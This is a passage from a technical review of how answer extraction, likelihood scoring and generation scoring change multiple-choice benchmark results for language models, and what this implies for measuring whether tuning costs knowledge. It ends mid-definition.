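*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic methods of extracting answers with human annotation. Four annotators read 1,000 MMLU responses from eight tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and recorded the option, if any, that each response gave as its answer. The table shows agreement as Cohen's kappa times 100, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The text patterns are 18 search rules, and xFinder-Llama is a language model fine-tuned to extract answers.

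| Method | Free response | Reasoning first | Fixed format | Solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| xFinder-Llama | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Letter scoring | 74.7 | – | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| Other annotators | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

Extraction is nearly as good as a human reader when the prompt fixes the answer format, and clearly worse when the model reasons first. But with xFinder extracting the answers, the models scored 1.7 points higher on average when they could answer freely than when the format was fixed, and 2.5 points higher on science and maths subjects. Letter scoring agreed with the annotators less than either extraction method did under every prompt where the researchers compared them.

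Using a language model as the extractor introduces other errors. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 responses in which the reasoning supports one option but the last line names another, and wanted xFinder to report no valid answer. xFinder-Llama did so for only 1.9% of them. This standard is debatable, since a teacher might well mark the last line. xFinder-Llama also reported no valid answer for only 10.9% of another 1,000 responses, which argued for several options at once, and that failure is harder to defend.

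xFinder sometimes also answered the question itself. The researchers gave it deliberately ambiguous responses that chose no option. With one such prompt on MMLU questions, xFinder-Llama assigned a letter to 58.9% of the responses, and 68.2% of those letters were correct, compared with about 25% for guessing. In such cases the extractor's knowledge ends up in the score of the model under test.

#### Reasoning models

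Jo and colleagues compared five rules for extracting answers from reasoning models' responses. On MMLU, Qwen3-8B scored higher than both Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B with a strict rule that matches a few fixed phrases, such as "The answer is". It scored lowest of the three with a rule that accepts more phrasings. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-32B scored 15.3% with the strict rule and 68.4% with the broader one.

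On grade-school maths problems, the rule for extracting answers changed which of two models scored higher. When answers were extracted by searching near the end of the text, Qwen3-32B scored 33.3% and R1-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1, scored 69.2%. When the prompt asked for a set format and the rule matched that format, Qwen3-32B scored 93.5% and R1-Llama-8B scored 54.8%.

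One remedy, Answer Regeneration, feeds the reasoning back to the model and then applies letter scoring. On MMLU this beat the best extraction rule for all five models, by 1.2 to 5.0 points. The choice between the two methods also changes how much reasoning appears to help. Qwen3-32B scored 78.4% by likelihood without reasoning. With reasoning it scored 82.1% under the best extraction rule and 87.1% with regeneration, apparent gains of 3.7 and 8.7 points respectively.

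Jo and colleagues cite the method's ranking of the Qwen3 models by size as evidence in its favour, but that assumes the larger models were better at this test. Regeneration may also supply answers that the original reasoning had not reached. R1-Llama-8B's reasoning scored 68.8% when the same model produced the final letter and 72.5% when Qwen3-8B did, and some of the 3.7-point difference may come from Qwen3-8B working out answers itself.

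### Responses with no recoverable answer

The evaluator also has to decide what to do with responses in which the rule finds no answer. Suppose a model attempts $n$ questions, the rule finds an answer in $v$ of the responses, and $c$ of those answers are correct. The score can be $c/n$, which counts unparsed responses as wrong, or $c/v$, which excludes them.

On a task that asks for the type of weakness behind a software vulnerability, the rule found an answer in only 2 of Gemma-4's 1,000 responses, and both were correct. The released code drops unparsed responses, so it reported 100% accuracy. Counting all 1,000 responses gives 0.2%. Berriche and colleagues treat 0.2% as the corrected score, and it describes those responses fairly, since many were just a repeated number. But it greatly underestimates what Gemma-4 knows, because the model scored 70.9% under the standardised settings.

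Dropping unparsed responses can still leave the estimate below the model's real ability. On a SECURE task about software weaknesses, Gemma-4 scored 0.6% on all questions, 42.9% on those with a parsed answer, and 92.3% under the standardised settings. The few responses that parse don't represent what the model can do. Reporting $v/n$ next to the score at least lets readers see the problem.

### Both methods on the same models

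Berriche and colleagues scored the eight open models by likelihood and by generation on RedSage-Bench and MMLU-CS, the computer security questions from MMLU. The generated scores in the table come from the pattern search on RedSage-Bench, without the line-break stop sequence. The last column gives the average over RedSage-Bench's five tasks under the standardised settings, where GPT-5.4 extracted and marked the answers.

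| Model | MMLU-CS: likelihood | Generation | RedSage-Bench: likelihood | Generation | Standardised generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 66.0% | 59.0% | 86.6% | 45.7% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3.6 | 80.0% | 57.0% | 59.2% | 85.9% | 87.3% |
| Llama-3.3 | 82.0% | 78.0% | 84.8% | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| GPT-OSS | 49.0% | 36.0% | 26.7% | 25.5% | 84.7% |
| Primus-Nemotron | 87.0% | 87.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 85.7% |
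| Primus-Merged | 83.0% | 66.0% | 73.8% | 79.0% | 75.1% |
| Foundation-Sec | 80.0% | 80.0% | 74.4% | 78.2% | 75.4% |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | 85.0% | 81.0% | 84.2% | 85.3% | 84.8% |

On RedSage-Bench, the median gap between the two methods is 2.8 points, but the gap is 40.9 points for Gemma-4 and 26.7 points in the other direction for Qwen3.6, so neither method consistently gives higher scores. The standardised scores suggest that Gemma-4's score was far too low under the original generation set-up and that Qwen3.6's was too low under likelihood scoring.

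GPT-OSS is the most worrying case because it shows that two scoring methods can agree because both have failed. Its two scores differ by just 1.2 points, but both are close to the 25% expected from guessing. Under the standardised settings, the model scored 84.7%.

On MMLU-CS, six models score higher under likelihood scoring than under generation-based scoring, and two score the same. The set has only 100 questions, so each is worth one point and the smaller gaps mean little, but the gaps of 23 points for Qwen3.6 and 17 for Primus-Merged are too large to dismiss.

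The standardised scores are also an imperfect reference. Primus-Nemotron's score on MMLU-CS fell from 87% to 76% under standardised scoring. The extraction itself seems sound, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 re-marked stored responses and agreed with GPT-5.4's verdict on 99.6% of them. GPT-5.4 also marked 113 of 120 deliberately difficult responses correctly.

Standardising the settings moved nine of the ten models at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. On five of the eight benchmarks, changing the prompt and generation settings reordered the models more than changing how answers were extracted. Extracting answers again from the stored responses with a better rule would therefore fix only part of the problem.

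### How format errors can favour the tuned checkpoint

A base checkpoint may answer correctly and then keep generating text, as Llama 3.1 405B Base did. If it invents a second question and answers it, a rule that takes the last answer letter in the response will score the answer to the wrong question. After tuning, the model is more likely to end with its answer in the requested form, so its score can rise even if it has learned no new facts.

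Let $K$ be the share of questions on which the model's intended answer is correct, and $F$ the share of responses from which the rule recovers that answer. If extraction fails equally often on right and wrong answers, and failures count as wrong, the score is

$$S=K\times F.$$

Suppose the base checkpoint has $K=0.70$ and $F=0.80$, and the tuned one has $K=0.68$ and $F=0.98$. The score rises from 56% to about 67%, even though knowledge, $K$, falls slightly. An evaluator looking only at the scores would conclude that there was no alignment tax.

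This is an inference, because Berriche, Molfese, Jo and their colleagues tested only models that had already been through some post-training, and none of them measured $F$ in both a base checkpoint and its tuned version. But since released chat models can fail to produce a readable answer on most of a benchmark, base checkpoints probably have some trouble too. Solved examples in the prompt should shrink the bias.

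The bias can also favor the base checkpoint. Under exact match, a base checkpoint that copies the examples' format and writes only a letter would outscore a tuned one that adds an explanation. RedSage-Qwen3, which was trained with DPO, scored 10.8% under exact match and 86.0% when its output only had to begin with the answer. Stopping generation at a line break similarly helps a base checkpoint that keeps writing after its answer, but can cut off a tuned model that reasons first.

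### Using the options as clues

Even a perfectly extracted answer may not show that the model could have recalled it unprompted. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, with and without answer options. They define exploitation as the accuracy that the options add beyond lucky guessing. If a model scores $A_{FT}$ in free text and $A_{MC}$ with $k$ options in view, then

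$$E=\left(A_{MC}-\frac{1}{k}\right)-A_{FT}\cdot\frac{k-1}{k}.$$

For example, a model that solves 60% of questions in free text and guesses on the rest would score 70% when the questions have four options. If it scores 80%, $E$ is 10 points.

Large models that could reason after seeing the options tended to score much higher than they did on free-text answers, and reasoning models gained the most. When models reasoned before seeing the options and then picked one without further reasoning, multiple-choice accuracy remained a good proxy for free-text accuracy. Making the wrong options harder did not reliably reduce how much models exploited the options.

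Raman and colleagues also replaced some options, including some correct ones, with a statement that no other option was correct. When that statement was the right choice, DeepSeek-R1 70B picked it only 58% of the time. This is consistent with the model relying on finding a plausible option in the list.

The size of $E$ is less certain than its direction. The automatic grader required free-text answers to have a matching number or expression, so a correct answer in an unexpected form would lower $A_{FT}$ and make the model look more exploitative. The researchers also matched each free-text answer to the closest option and report that reasoning models still gained substantially, so grading errors probably don't explain the whole effect.

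In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) showed 12 models only the answer options, without the question. All of them scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC. Written reasoning significantly raised these options-only scores in just 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

The researchers then read the models' reasoning to see how they answered without the question, and found that some of the tricks were shallow. Given a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because the others belong in a kitchen. The engine was the correct answer to the hidden question, which was about demonstrating an exothermic reaction. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle, which was wrong.

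More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out options that were false, or guessed the missing question and answered it. When models tried to guess the question on ARC, their guess matched the original's meaning in 83% of responses with the correct choice and 9% of those with a wrong one. Balepur and colleagues treat the written reasoning as only weak evidence of how a model reached its answer, and they can't rule out that the models had seen some questions in training.

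Given their results, "exploitation" sounds too harsh. A model that rejects an option because it knows that spiders eat insects, not grass, is using retained knowledge, even if it could not have produced the answer without the list. But preference tuning or RLVR could also make a model better at elimination without adding facts. Letter scoring doesn't let a model eliminate options in writing, so a tuned model's written score can exceed its letter score because of test-taking skill as well as knowledge that its first token didn't reveal.

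## Does the scoring method change the measured effect of tuning?

The measured effect of tuning is the tuned checkpoint's score minus the base checkpoint's. For a scoring method $m$,

$$\Delta_m=S_m(\text{tuned})-S_m(\text{base}).$$

A negative $\Delta_m$ looks like an alignment tax. Two methods can give quite different scores and still agree about the effect of tuning. For generation scoring and letter scoring,

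$$\Delta_{\text{gen}}-\Delta_{\text{letter}}=\bigl[S_{\text{gen}}-S_{\text{letter}}\bigr]_{\text{tuned}}-\bigl[S_{\text{gen}}-S_{\text{letter}}\bigr]_{\text{base}}.$$

If generation-based scoring lowers a model's score by 3 points relative to log-likelihood scoring of the answer letters, both before and after tuning, the measured effect of tuning is the same with either method. It differs between methods if tuning makes the model's written answers easier to extract, or moves its first-token probability away from the answer letters.

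### Llama 2 before and after tuning

In early 2024, Lyu and colleagues used three methods to score five base models and their tuned versions. The models are long outdated, but comparisons this complete are still rare. For both likelihood methods, the prompt listed the options and continued with "The correct answer is". The main experiment used no solved examples.

The table gives $\Delta$ in percentage points for the three Llama 2 pairs, calculated from the published accuracies. The last two columns show how often each likelihood method chose the same option as the written answer, before and after tuning. Belebele is a reading test in which a passage contains the answer.

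| Benchmark | Size | Generation | Letter | Answer text | Agreement: letter | Agreement: answer text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7B | +7.4 | +9.5 | +4.7 | 69.3% → 81.4% | 26.5% → 53.9% |
| MMLU | 13B | +5.3 | +3.9 | +0.9 | 59.1% → 76.2% | 49.5% → 67.0% |
| MMLU | 70B | −2.5 | −3.5 | −4.1 | 76.4% → 84.5% | 62.6% → 71.6% |
| TruthfulQA | 7B | +39.2 | +12.6 | −0.9 | 26.4% → 82.9% | 24.7% → 26.4% |
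| TruthfulQA | 13B | −3.5 | −2.9 | +0.9 | 63.2% → 76.0% | 28.2% → 28.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 70B | −1.4 | −16.4 | +4.4 | 64.5% → 78.1% | 26.4% → 59.5% |
| Belebele | 7B | +16.2 | +19.0 | +23.7 | 66.3% → 81.6% | 69.8% → 63.8% |
| Belebele | 13B | +16.7 | +18.3 | +21.5 | 63.3% → 84.3% | 52.7% → 69.4% |
| Belebele | 70B | +7.7 | +4.1 | +11.7 | 80.2% → 93.4% | 67.4% → 79.6% |

Under all three scoring methods, tuning raised the MMLU scores of the 7B and 13B models and lowered the 70B model's score by a few points. On TruthfulQA, the results differed by method. Tuning lowered the 70B model's score by 1.4 points with generation-based scoring and by 16.4 with letter scoring, but raised it by 4.4 with answer-text scoring.

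The other two pairs are Mistral-7B with its Instruct version, and LLaMA-1-7B with Vicuna-7B. On MMLU, the estimates vary most for the Vicuna pair, which loses 2.7 points by generation but gains 5.0 by letter and 17.0 by answer text. Across all five pairs and three benchmarks, the methods agree on the direction of the effect in 11 of 15 cases. The median gap between the highest and lowest estimate is 7.1 points, so an alignment tax of two or three points could easily be a product of the scoring method.

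Scoring the base model with one method and the tuned model with another can reverse the measured effect of tuning, even when the two methods agree on its direction. On TruthfulQA, Llama-2-70B scored 52.2% by answer-letter likelihood, and its chat version scored 55.6% by generation. The usual practice of scoring base models by likelihood and chat models by generation would therefore show a gain of 3.4 points, although either method shows a loss when applied to both models.

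Differences in the prompt can also distort the comparison. *RedSage* (2026), which presents a family of cybersecurity models, reports an average of 80.81% on related benchmarks for Qwen3-8B-Base and 75.71% for the tuned Qwen3-8B. The base model's prompt included five solved examples and the tuned model's included none, so the 5-point drop is not a usable estimate of the effect of tuning.

#### How far to trust these figures

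The 16.4-point loss may be an error. Lyu and colleagues also report that, for Llama-2-70B-chat on TruthfulQA, the correct answers from letter scoring and generation overlap by 90.9%. If this means that 90.9% of the questions answered correctly by generation were also answered correctly under letter scoring, then accuracy under letter scoring must be at least $0.909\times55.6\approx50.5$ percent, but the reported figure is 35.8%.

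The description of the overlap is imprecise, but the opposite reading, as a share of the letter method's correct answers, would make several of the Belebele figures impossible. At least one of the TruthfulQA figures therefore seems to be wrong. If the letter score is the wrong one, the true loss is at most 1.7 points. The TruthfulQA figures for the 7B chat model conflict in a similar way, so the MMLU and Belebele rows deserve more weight.

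Tuning raised the agreement between letters and written answers in all nine rows, even though chat models are the ones that open with "Sure". Without solved examples, little in the prompt leads a base model to write a clear answer. The prompt's ending probably helped the chat models too, because it works like an answer prefix. Llama-2-7B-chat's letters and written answers differed on 18.6% of MMLU questions here, compared with 51.4% in the 2024 study by Wang, Ma and colleagues.

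The base models' scores on written answers are probably too low for the same reason, which would exaggerate the gains from tuning under generation scoring. But the largest gains on Belebele come from answer-text scoring, so a failure to write readable answers can't fully explain the gains from tuning. The Belebele gains are weak evidence that tuning added knowledge, because the passage supplies the facts. Solved examples might have helped the base models, but agreement between likelihood scoring and written answers fell for all four 7B models that the researchers tested with them.

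These results don't isolate the effect of preference tuning, because the chat models went through both SFT and RLHF and Meta did not release the checkpoints in between. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a forecasting study, has the same limitation with later Llama models. It attributes the differences to "post-training" as a whole because the comparison bundles RLHF with instruction tuning, safety filtering and formatting.

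### Hiding the options

Both of Lyu and colleagues' likelihood methods show the model the list of options. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) uses a likelihood method that leaves the list out. It compares ranking statements by likelihood with written answers on 88,910 questions from 10 datasets, including MMLU-Pro, ARC, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA. The study covers 95 open models, 45 base and 50 tuned, with about 0.1 to 104 billion parameters.

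The researchers used a language model to turn each question into one declarative sentence per answer option. They then had two other models check a sample of 900 questions, and these judged that 99% of the sentences kept the original meaning. One of the two also judged that, for 95% of the questions, the sentences shared a template and differed only in the answer.

The researchers took the sentence with the lowest perplexity as the model's answer. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token, so this is the same as choosing the sentence with the highest length-normalised score. For the written answers, models generated up to 15 tokens with greedy decoding, and a search rule extracted the option from the text.

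Accuracy rose slowly with model size under statement ranking and steeply in written answers. Under statement ranking, base and tuned models followed roughly the same curve. Small models often scored higher by statement ranking than in writing, while large models scored much higher in writing. Written accuracy overtook ranking accuracy at a smaller size in tuned models than in base models. The individual datasets showed the same pattern, although the size at which this happened varied. On SciQ, a set of science questions where statement ranking already scored 65% to 85%, models had to be larger than on OpenBookQA before their written answers did better.

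Tuning had almost no effect when measured by statement ranking, but written answers showed a clear gain. A control experiment suggests that whether the model sees the answer options matters more than whether scoring uses likelihood or generation. The researchers gave 51 of the models the question and the full list of options, then chose the option whose text had the lowest perplexity. Accuracy rose with model size much as it did for written answers. The two scores had a correlation of 0.54, and their slopes did not differ significantly ($p=0.58$).

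The control doesn't show that likelihood scoring with visible options is interchangeable with generation. With a correlation of 0.54, individual models can score quite differently under the two methods, and the slopes may differ even though the study didn't detect a difference. Statement ranking removes the question and the instructions as well as the options. The study has no condition that keeps the question but hides the options, which is the usual form of answer-text scoring, so it can't establish which of these omissions flattens the curve.

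The control improved on the main experiment in one way, by giving every model the same prompt. In the main experiment, base models completed a sentence about the correct letter, while tuned models answered a direct question, using their chat template if they had one. Tuned models may therefore have reached the crossover earlier partly because their prompt suited them better. The extraction rule also marked a response wrong if it named several options, which would penalise a base model that repeated the list of options.

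#### Does tuning only improve answer selection?

Bondielli and colleagues think instruction tuning mainly teaches a model to turn its existing preferences between statements into a choice of option, without changing those preferences much. They call these preferences diffuse because the best and second-best statements usually had almost the same perplexity.

This last observation is weaker evidence than it looks, because we should expect two statements that share most of their tokens to have nearly equal perplexities, even when the model clearly favors one. Suppose two 20-token statements differ only in their final token, to which the model gives a probability of 0.6 in one and 0.2 in the other. The model favors the first statement three to one, but perplexity averages over all 20 tokens, so the second statement's perplexity is only $3^{1/20}\approx1.056$ times the first's, for example 10.56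 compared with 10.

A flat curve could also mean that statement ranking is bad at detecting knowledge. A model with 70 billion parameters surely knows far more science than one with a billion, yet its statement-ranking score is only modestly higher. If such a large difference in knowledge hardly changes the score, a small loss from tuning probably wouldn't change it noticeably. The near-identical curves for base and tuned models are therefore not strong evidence that tuning leaves knowledge intact.

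The "tuned" group also combines models with different kinds of post-training. The researchers fitted curves across whole groups instead of comparing each tuned model's score with its base model's, so gains in some pairs could offset losses in others.

### GPT-4 on exams

The best-known estimate of how RLHF affected a large model's capability comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI ran the multiple-choice sections of 28 exams on the GPT-4 base model and on the model after RLHF. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model averaged 74.0%, and OpenAI concluded that post-training had not substantially altered the base model's capability.

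OpenAI used generation rather than likelihood scoring, even to test a base model on multiple-choice questions. The prompt contained solved problems with explanations. Each model then wrote its own explanation, sampled at a temperature of 0.3, and the evaluators took the answer letter from it. In some runs, the model instead chose a letter in an extra step after its explanation.

OpenAI left free-response questions out of the comparison because its method of sampling those answers probably favoured a model that could follow instructions. The multiple-choice prompts included solved problems, which gave the base model a pattern to continue and made the comparison fairer than one that required it to chat.

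The average conceals large differences between exams. Scores rose on 13 of them and fell on 15.

| Exam | Base | After RLHF | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 58.3% | 71.7% | +13.4 |
| AMC 12 (maths competition) | 20.0% | 32.0% | +12.0 |
| GRE Quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% | +10.0 |
| SAT Writing | 90.9% | 84.1% | −6.8 |
| AP Calculus BC | 66.7% | 57.8% | −8.9 |
| AP Microeconomics | 90.0% | 76.7% | −13.3 |

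Many of these exams are short. The 12-point gain on the AMC 12, for example, is three more correct answers out of 25. If we treat the 28 exams as a random sample of possible exams, the 95% confidence interval for the average change runs from a loss of about 2.3 points to a gain of about 2.9. This is good evidence against a large average loss, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

OpenAI did not publish likelihood scores for the same exams, so we can't tell whether a different scoring method would have changed the result. OpenAI's comparison fits more recent letter-scored results on MMLU by Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, where tuned models were on average slightly more accurate than their base versions.

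Model size may also matter. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic reported that RLHF tended to raise scores on six language and question-answering benchmarks for large models and lower them for small ones. Listing the options in the prompt also helped large models and hurt small ones. An estimate from a small model in one prompt format is therefore weak evidence about a large model.

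### Question-answer data in pretraining

The scoring method can also change how models rank before any post-training. *DAVINCI-LLM* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of pretraining, scored base models on MMLU by likelihood and by written reasoning. Qwen-2.5-3B trailed OLMo-2-7B by 0.2 points under likelihood scoring but led it by 2.9 points when both wrote out their reasoning.

They attribute the reversal to question-answer data in pretraining, which teaches a model facts and also gives it practice in turning a question into an explicit answer. Likelihood scoring would reflect the facts, while generation-based scoring would also reflect the practice. This is plausible, but comparing these two models doesn't test it, because they differ in size, developer and most of their training data. A gap of 0.2 points is also close to a tie, so "reversal" slightly overstates the result.

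Qin and colleagues trained versions of their 3-billion-parameter model in which question-answer data made up 30%, 50% or 70% of a late stage of pretraining. After 419 billion tokens, the 70% version scored 5.2 points higher than the 30% version on both code and science, but only 0.4 points higher on general knowledge. Scoring these versions on MMLU by both methods would be a much better test of the explanation, because they differ only in their data mixture.

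If the explanation is right, the measured gain from tuning depends partly on how many questions with answers the base model has already seen. If two base checkpoints have the same knowledge but one has seen many more such questions, that one would start with a higher generation score, leaving less for post-training to improve. The other would show a bigger gain from the same tuning under generation scoring, even if both ended up equally capable. Likelihood scores should be less affected, although a model still has to learn the lettered format before letter scoring works.

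### Separating the stages

A base-to-chat comparison combines kinds of training that can have opposite effects. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), SFT lowered a model's average on six benchmarks outside maths by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning applied directly to the same base model left the average about the same. Ettinger and colleagues found that further SFT on the preferred responses from Olmo 3's preference data lowered every score they checked, while DPO improved on the initial SFT model.

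The Allen Institute for AI has released the base, SFT, DPO and final checkpoints of its Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 models. An evaluator could score all four stages by likelihood and by generation and calculate $\Delta_m$ for each step, but no published study appears to have done this. The developers' own tables generally use one method per benchmark, and outside researchers have used the checkpoints for other purposes. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), for example, follows Tülu 3 8B and Olmo 3 7B through all four stages to study how similar models' responses are. The base models needed three solved examples because they tended to be unstable when asked questions directly.

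*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) comes closest to isolating the effect of preference tuning. Each cell below gives the scores after SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order. MMLU and PopQA (short factual questions without answer options) are scored on the model's written answers. TruthfulQA is scored with MC2, the share of probability the model assigns to the true answers.

| Model | MMLU | PopQA | TruthfulQA (MC2) |
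|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 36.4 → 39.9 → 40.0 | 12.7 → 12.3 → 12.9 | 42.1 → 46.4 → 48.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 61.1 → 60.8 → 61.3 | 23.6 → 23.5 → 23.2 | 48.6 → 56.0 → 56.5 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 68.0 → 67.9 → 68.5 | 29.4 → 29.0 → 28.8 | 57.1 → 63.9 → 64.3 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 76.1 → 78.0 → 77.3 | 35.4 → 36.4 → 37.5 | 61.3 → 73.5 → 73.2 |

DPO lowered knowledge scores on written answers by at most 0.4 points, on PopQA, and raised MMLU by 3.5 points for the 1B model and 1.9 points for the 32B model. RLVR changed these scores by at most 1.1 points. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports similarly small changes from RLVR on a wider set of benchmarks, where the average rose from 64.4 to 64.8 for the 8B model and from 75.9 to 76.0 for the 70B model.

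DPO raised the likelihood-based score more, adding 4.3 to 12.2 points to MC2, although the 1B model gained almost as much on MMLU. The table can't show that the scoring method caused the difference, because the benchmark also changes. Sharpening alone can raise MC2 if a model already favours true answers. The gain could also be real, since the judge model that produced the preference data rated responses for truthfulness and honesty, among other qualities.

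The table leaves out the base checkpoints. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, included them when they measured written accuracy at all four stages, using 200 questions from each benchmark. These are the MMLU results:

| Model | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3.1 8B | 41.5% | 60.4% | 63.8% | 62.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 35.8% | 49.9% | 56.2% | 56.3% |

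For OLMo 2 7B, DPO appears to raise the score by 6.3 points here, but it lowered the score by 0.3 points in the developers' table. Both evaluations scored written answers. With only 200 questions, sampling error could explain much of the discrepancy, and differences in the prompt or in answer extraction could explain the rest. The measured effect of preference tuning can thus differ more between two generation-based evaluations than results differed among the three methods for Llama-2-70B on MMLU.

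The base model's written score of 35.8% is even more doubtful. While developing OLMo 2 7B, the Allen Institute tested six experimental data mixtures for the last stage of pretraining. The averaged checkpoints from these runs, which are closely related to the released base model but not identical to it, scored far higher on MMLU in the lettered multiple-choice format, between 62.0% and 63.7%. Zhu and colleagues' written scores suggest that post-training as a whole added 20.5 points to OLMo 2 7B. Comparing the developers' written score for the final model, 61.3%, with the checkpoints' lettered scores instead suggests a loss of about 1 to 2 points.

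## Which score better reflects the knowledge a tuned model retains?

Two estimates of how post-training changed OLMo 2 7B's MMLU score differ by more than 20 points. Choosing between them is difficult partly because "knowledge" can mean information that remains in the model's weights, the ability to recognise the right answer among options, or the ability to produce it when asked.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with the band Oasis. A model may correctly answer that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there. The model's weights clearly hold the connection, and it might still pick Oasis from a list.

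Likelihood and generation scoring don't correspond neatly to recognition and production, because a written answer to a multiple-choice question is still a choice from a list.

| Test | What a correct answer shows |
|---|---|
| Letter scoring | The model recognises the answer without writing any reasoning |
| Written answer, options in view | The model recognises the answer, perhaps after reasoning |
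| Answer-text scoring, options hidden | The right text is more probable than the listed wrong ones, though the model might write something else |
| Written answer, no options | The model produces the answer |

If a model scores above chance, its weights must hold some relevant information. A score at chance doesn't show that the information is missing, because a model can hold a fact and still fail any one of these tests.

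### Stored facts that models fail to recall

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it after reading the article up to that point, either by continuing the text or by answering a question. They counted it as known only if the model could usually answer all four of their questions about it, two in the same direction as the article and two in reverse, as in the Oasis example.

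By these standards, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% without reasoning and 11% to 12% with it. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts in the article's direction and 74% in reverse. When the models could see answer options, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, so a multiple-choice test would not have revealed the weakness in reverse recall.

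The definitions probably exaggerate the gap, since a fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests but as known only if it passes all four. The study also didn't compare models before and after tuning. It does show that failing a recall question is weak evidence that a model lacks the fact, at least for the strongest models.

### The case for probabilities

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, argue that a question tests both whether a model has the information and whether it can report it. An evaluator can test subject–verb agreement directly by comparing the probabilities of "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". To test it by prompting, the evaluator quotes the same words and asks the model which word is most likely to come next.

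"Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models" (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares reading a model's probabilities directly with asking it questions in a prompt. The six models tested include text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning. The tasks were predicting words, judging which of two words is more plausible, and judging grammar. With a few exceptions, direct probabilities did at least as well as any of the three styles of prompt. The two methods also agreed less as the task and the prompt moved further from ordinary next-word prediction.

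Hu and Levy conclude that a model's failure when prompted does not prove that it lacks the knowledge being tested. They suggest borrowing the distinction in linguistics between competence, which is what a speaker knows, and performance, which is what the speaker does on a given occasion. A model's probabilities for sentences would then represent its competence, and its responses to prompts would represent its performance.

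Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral, Falcon and MPT. The task was to rate a plausible sentence, such as "The nanny tutored the boy", above a less plausible one, such as "The boy tutored the nanny". Comparing the sentences' log-probabilities worked well for every model, and tuning changed accuracy by 3 points or less in seven of nine comparisons. When the researchers instead asked about plausibility in a prompt, Falcon and MPT did no better than guessing.

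The largest change, however, counts against the view that probabilities are the safer measure. On sentences with two people, like the nanny example, tuning lowered Mistral's log-probability accuracy from 82% to 73%, but raised its accuracy from 63% to 84% when a prompt asked which of two numbered sentences was more plausible. The tuned model's better score (84%) is about as high as the base model's (82%), so the 9-point drop is poor evidence that tuning removed knowledge. Much of that drop came from sentences in the active voice, which suggests that tuning made the probabilities more sensitive to grammatical form.

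Both studies are also less relevant to generation scoring than their titles suggest. Hu and Levy read token probabilities in the prompted tests too, and Kauf and colleagues did so for three of their four prompts. Both studies therefore compare measuring a sentence's probability with asking the model a question about the sentence. The subject matter favours the first method, because grammatical and plausible sentences are common in text. That method may work less well for obscure facts, and Bondielli and colleagues found that statement ranking improved only slowly as models got larger.

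### The case for written answers

Hu and Levy also discuss the opposing view of the linguist Roni Katzir, who argued in 2023 that a language model's behaviour directly reflects its competence. People make slips that they can correct with more time or attention, but a language model's next-token probabilities depend only on its design, its weights and the text so far. On this view, a model that gives a wrong answer has no hidden competence that the answer fails to show.

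The stronger argument for generation-based scoring is practical. If tuning leaves a fact in the weights but no ordinary question retrieves it, a user is no better off than if the fact were gone, so the written answer is the natural thing to measure when deciding whether to release a model.

But what a user can get depends heavily on how the user asks and whether the model reasons first. For the reasoning models that Calderon and colleagues tested, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of facts that were stored but not directly known, and at most 20% of facts that were not stored. Contrary to Katzir's argument, more time does help these models, and it seems to do so mainly by giving them access to facts already in their weights.

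*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that reasoning let models reach answers to simple factual questions that they effectively could not reach otherwise. However, a model that invents facts while reasoning is more likely to get the final answer wrong. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) tested four reasoning models on two sets of trivia questions, with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step, and found that the models do not reason in the way that best retrieves facts unless prompted to. Even a reasoning model's score on written answers can therefore understate what it could recall.

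### Answers a model can rank but never writes

A third view is that neither kind of score captures everything a model knows. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. For a question $q$, let $\Omega$ be the set of all pairs of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $\tilde a$. For a scoring method $S$, the model's knowledge is the share of pairs in the right order:

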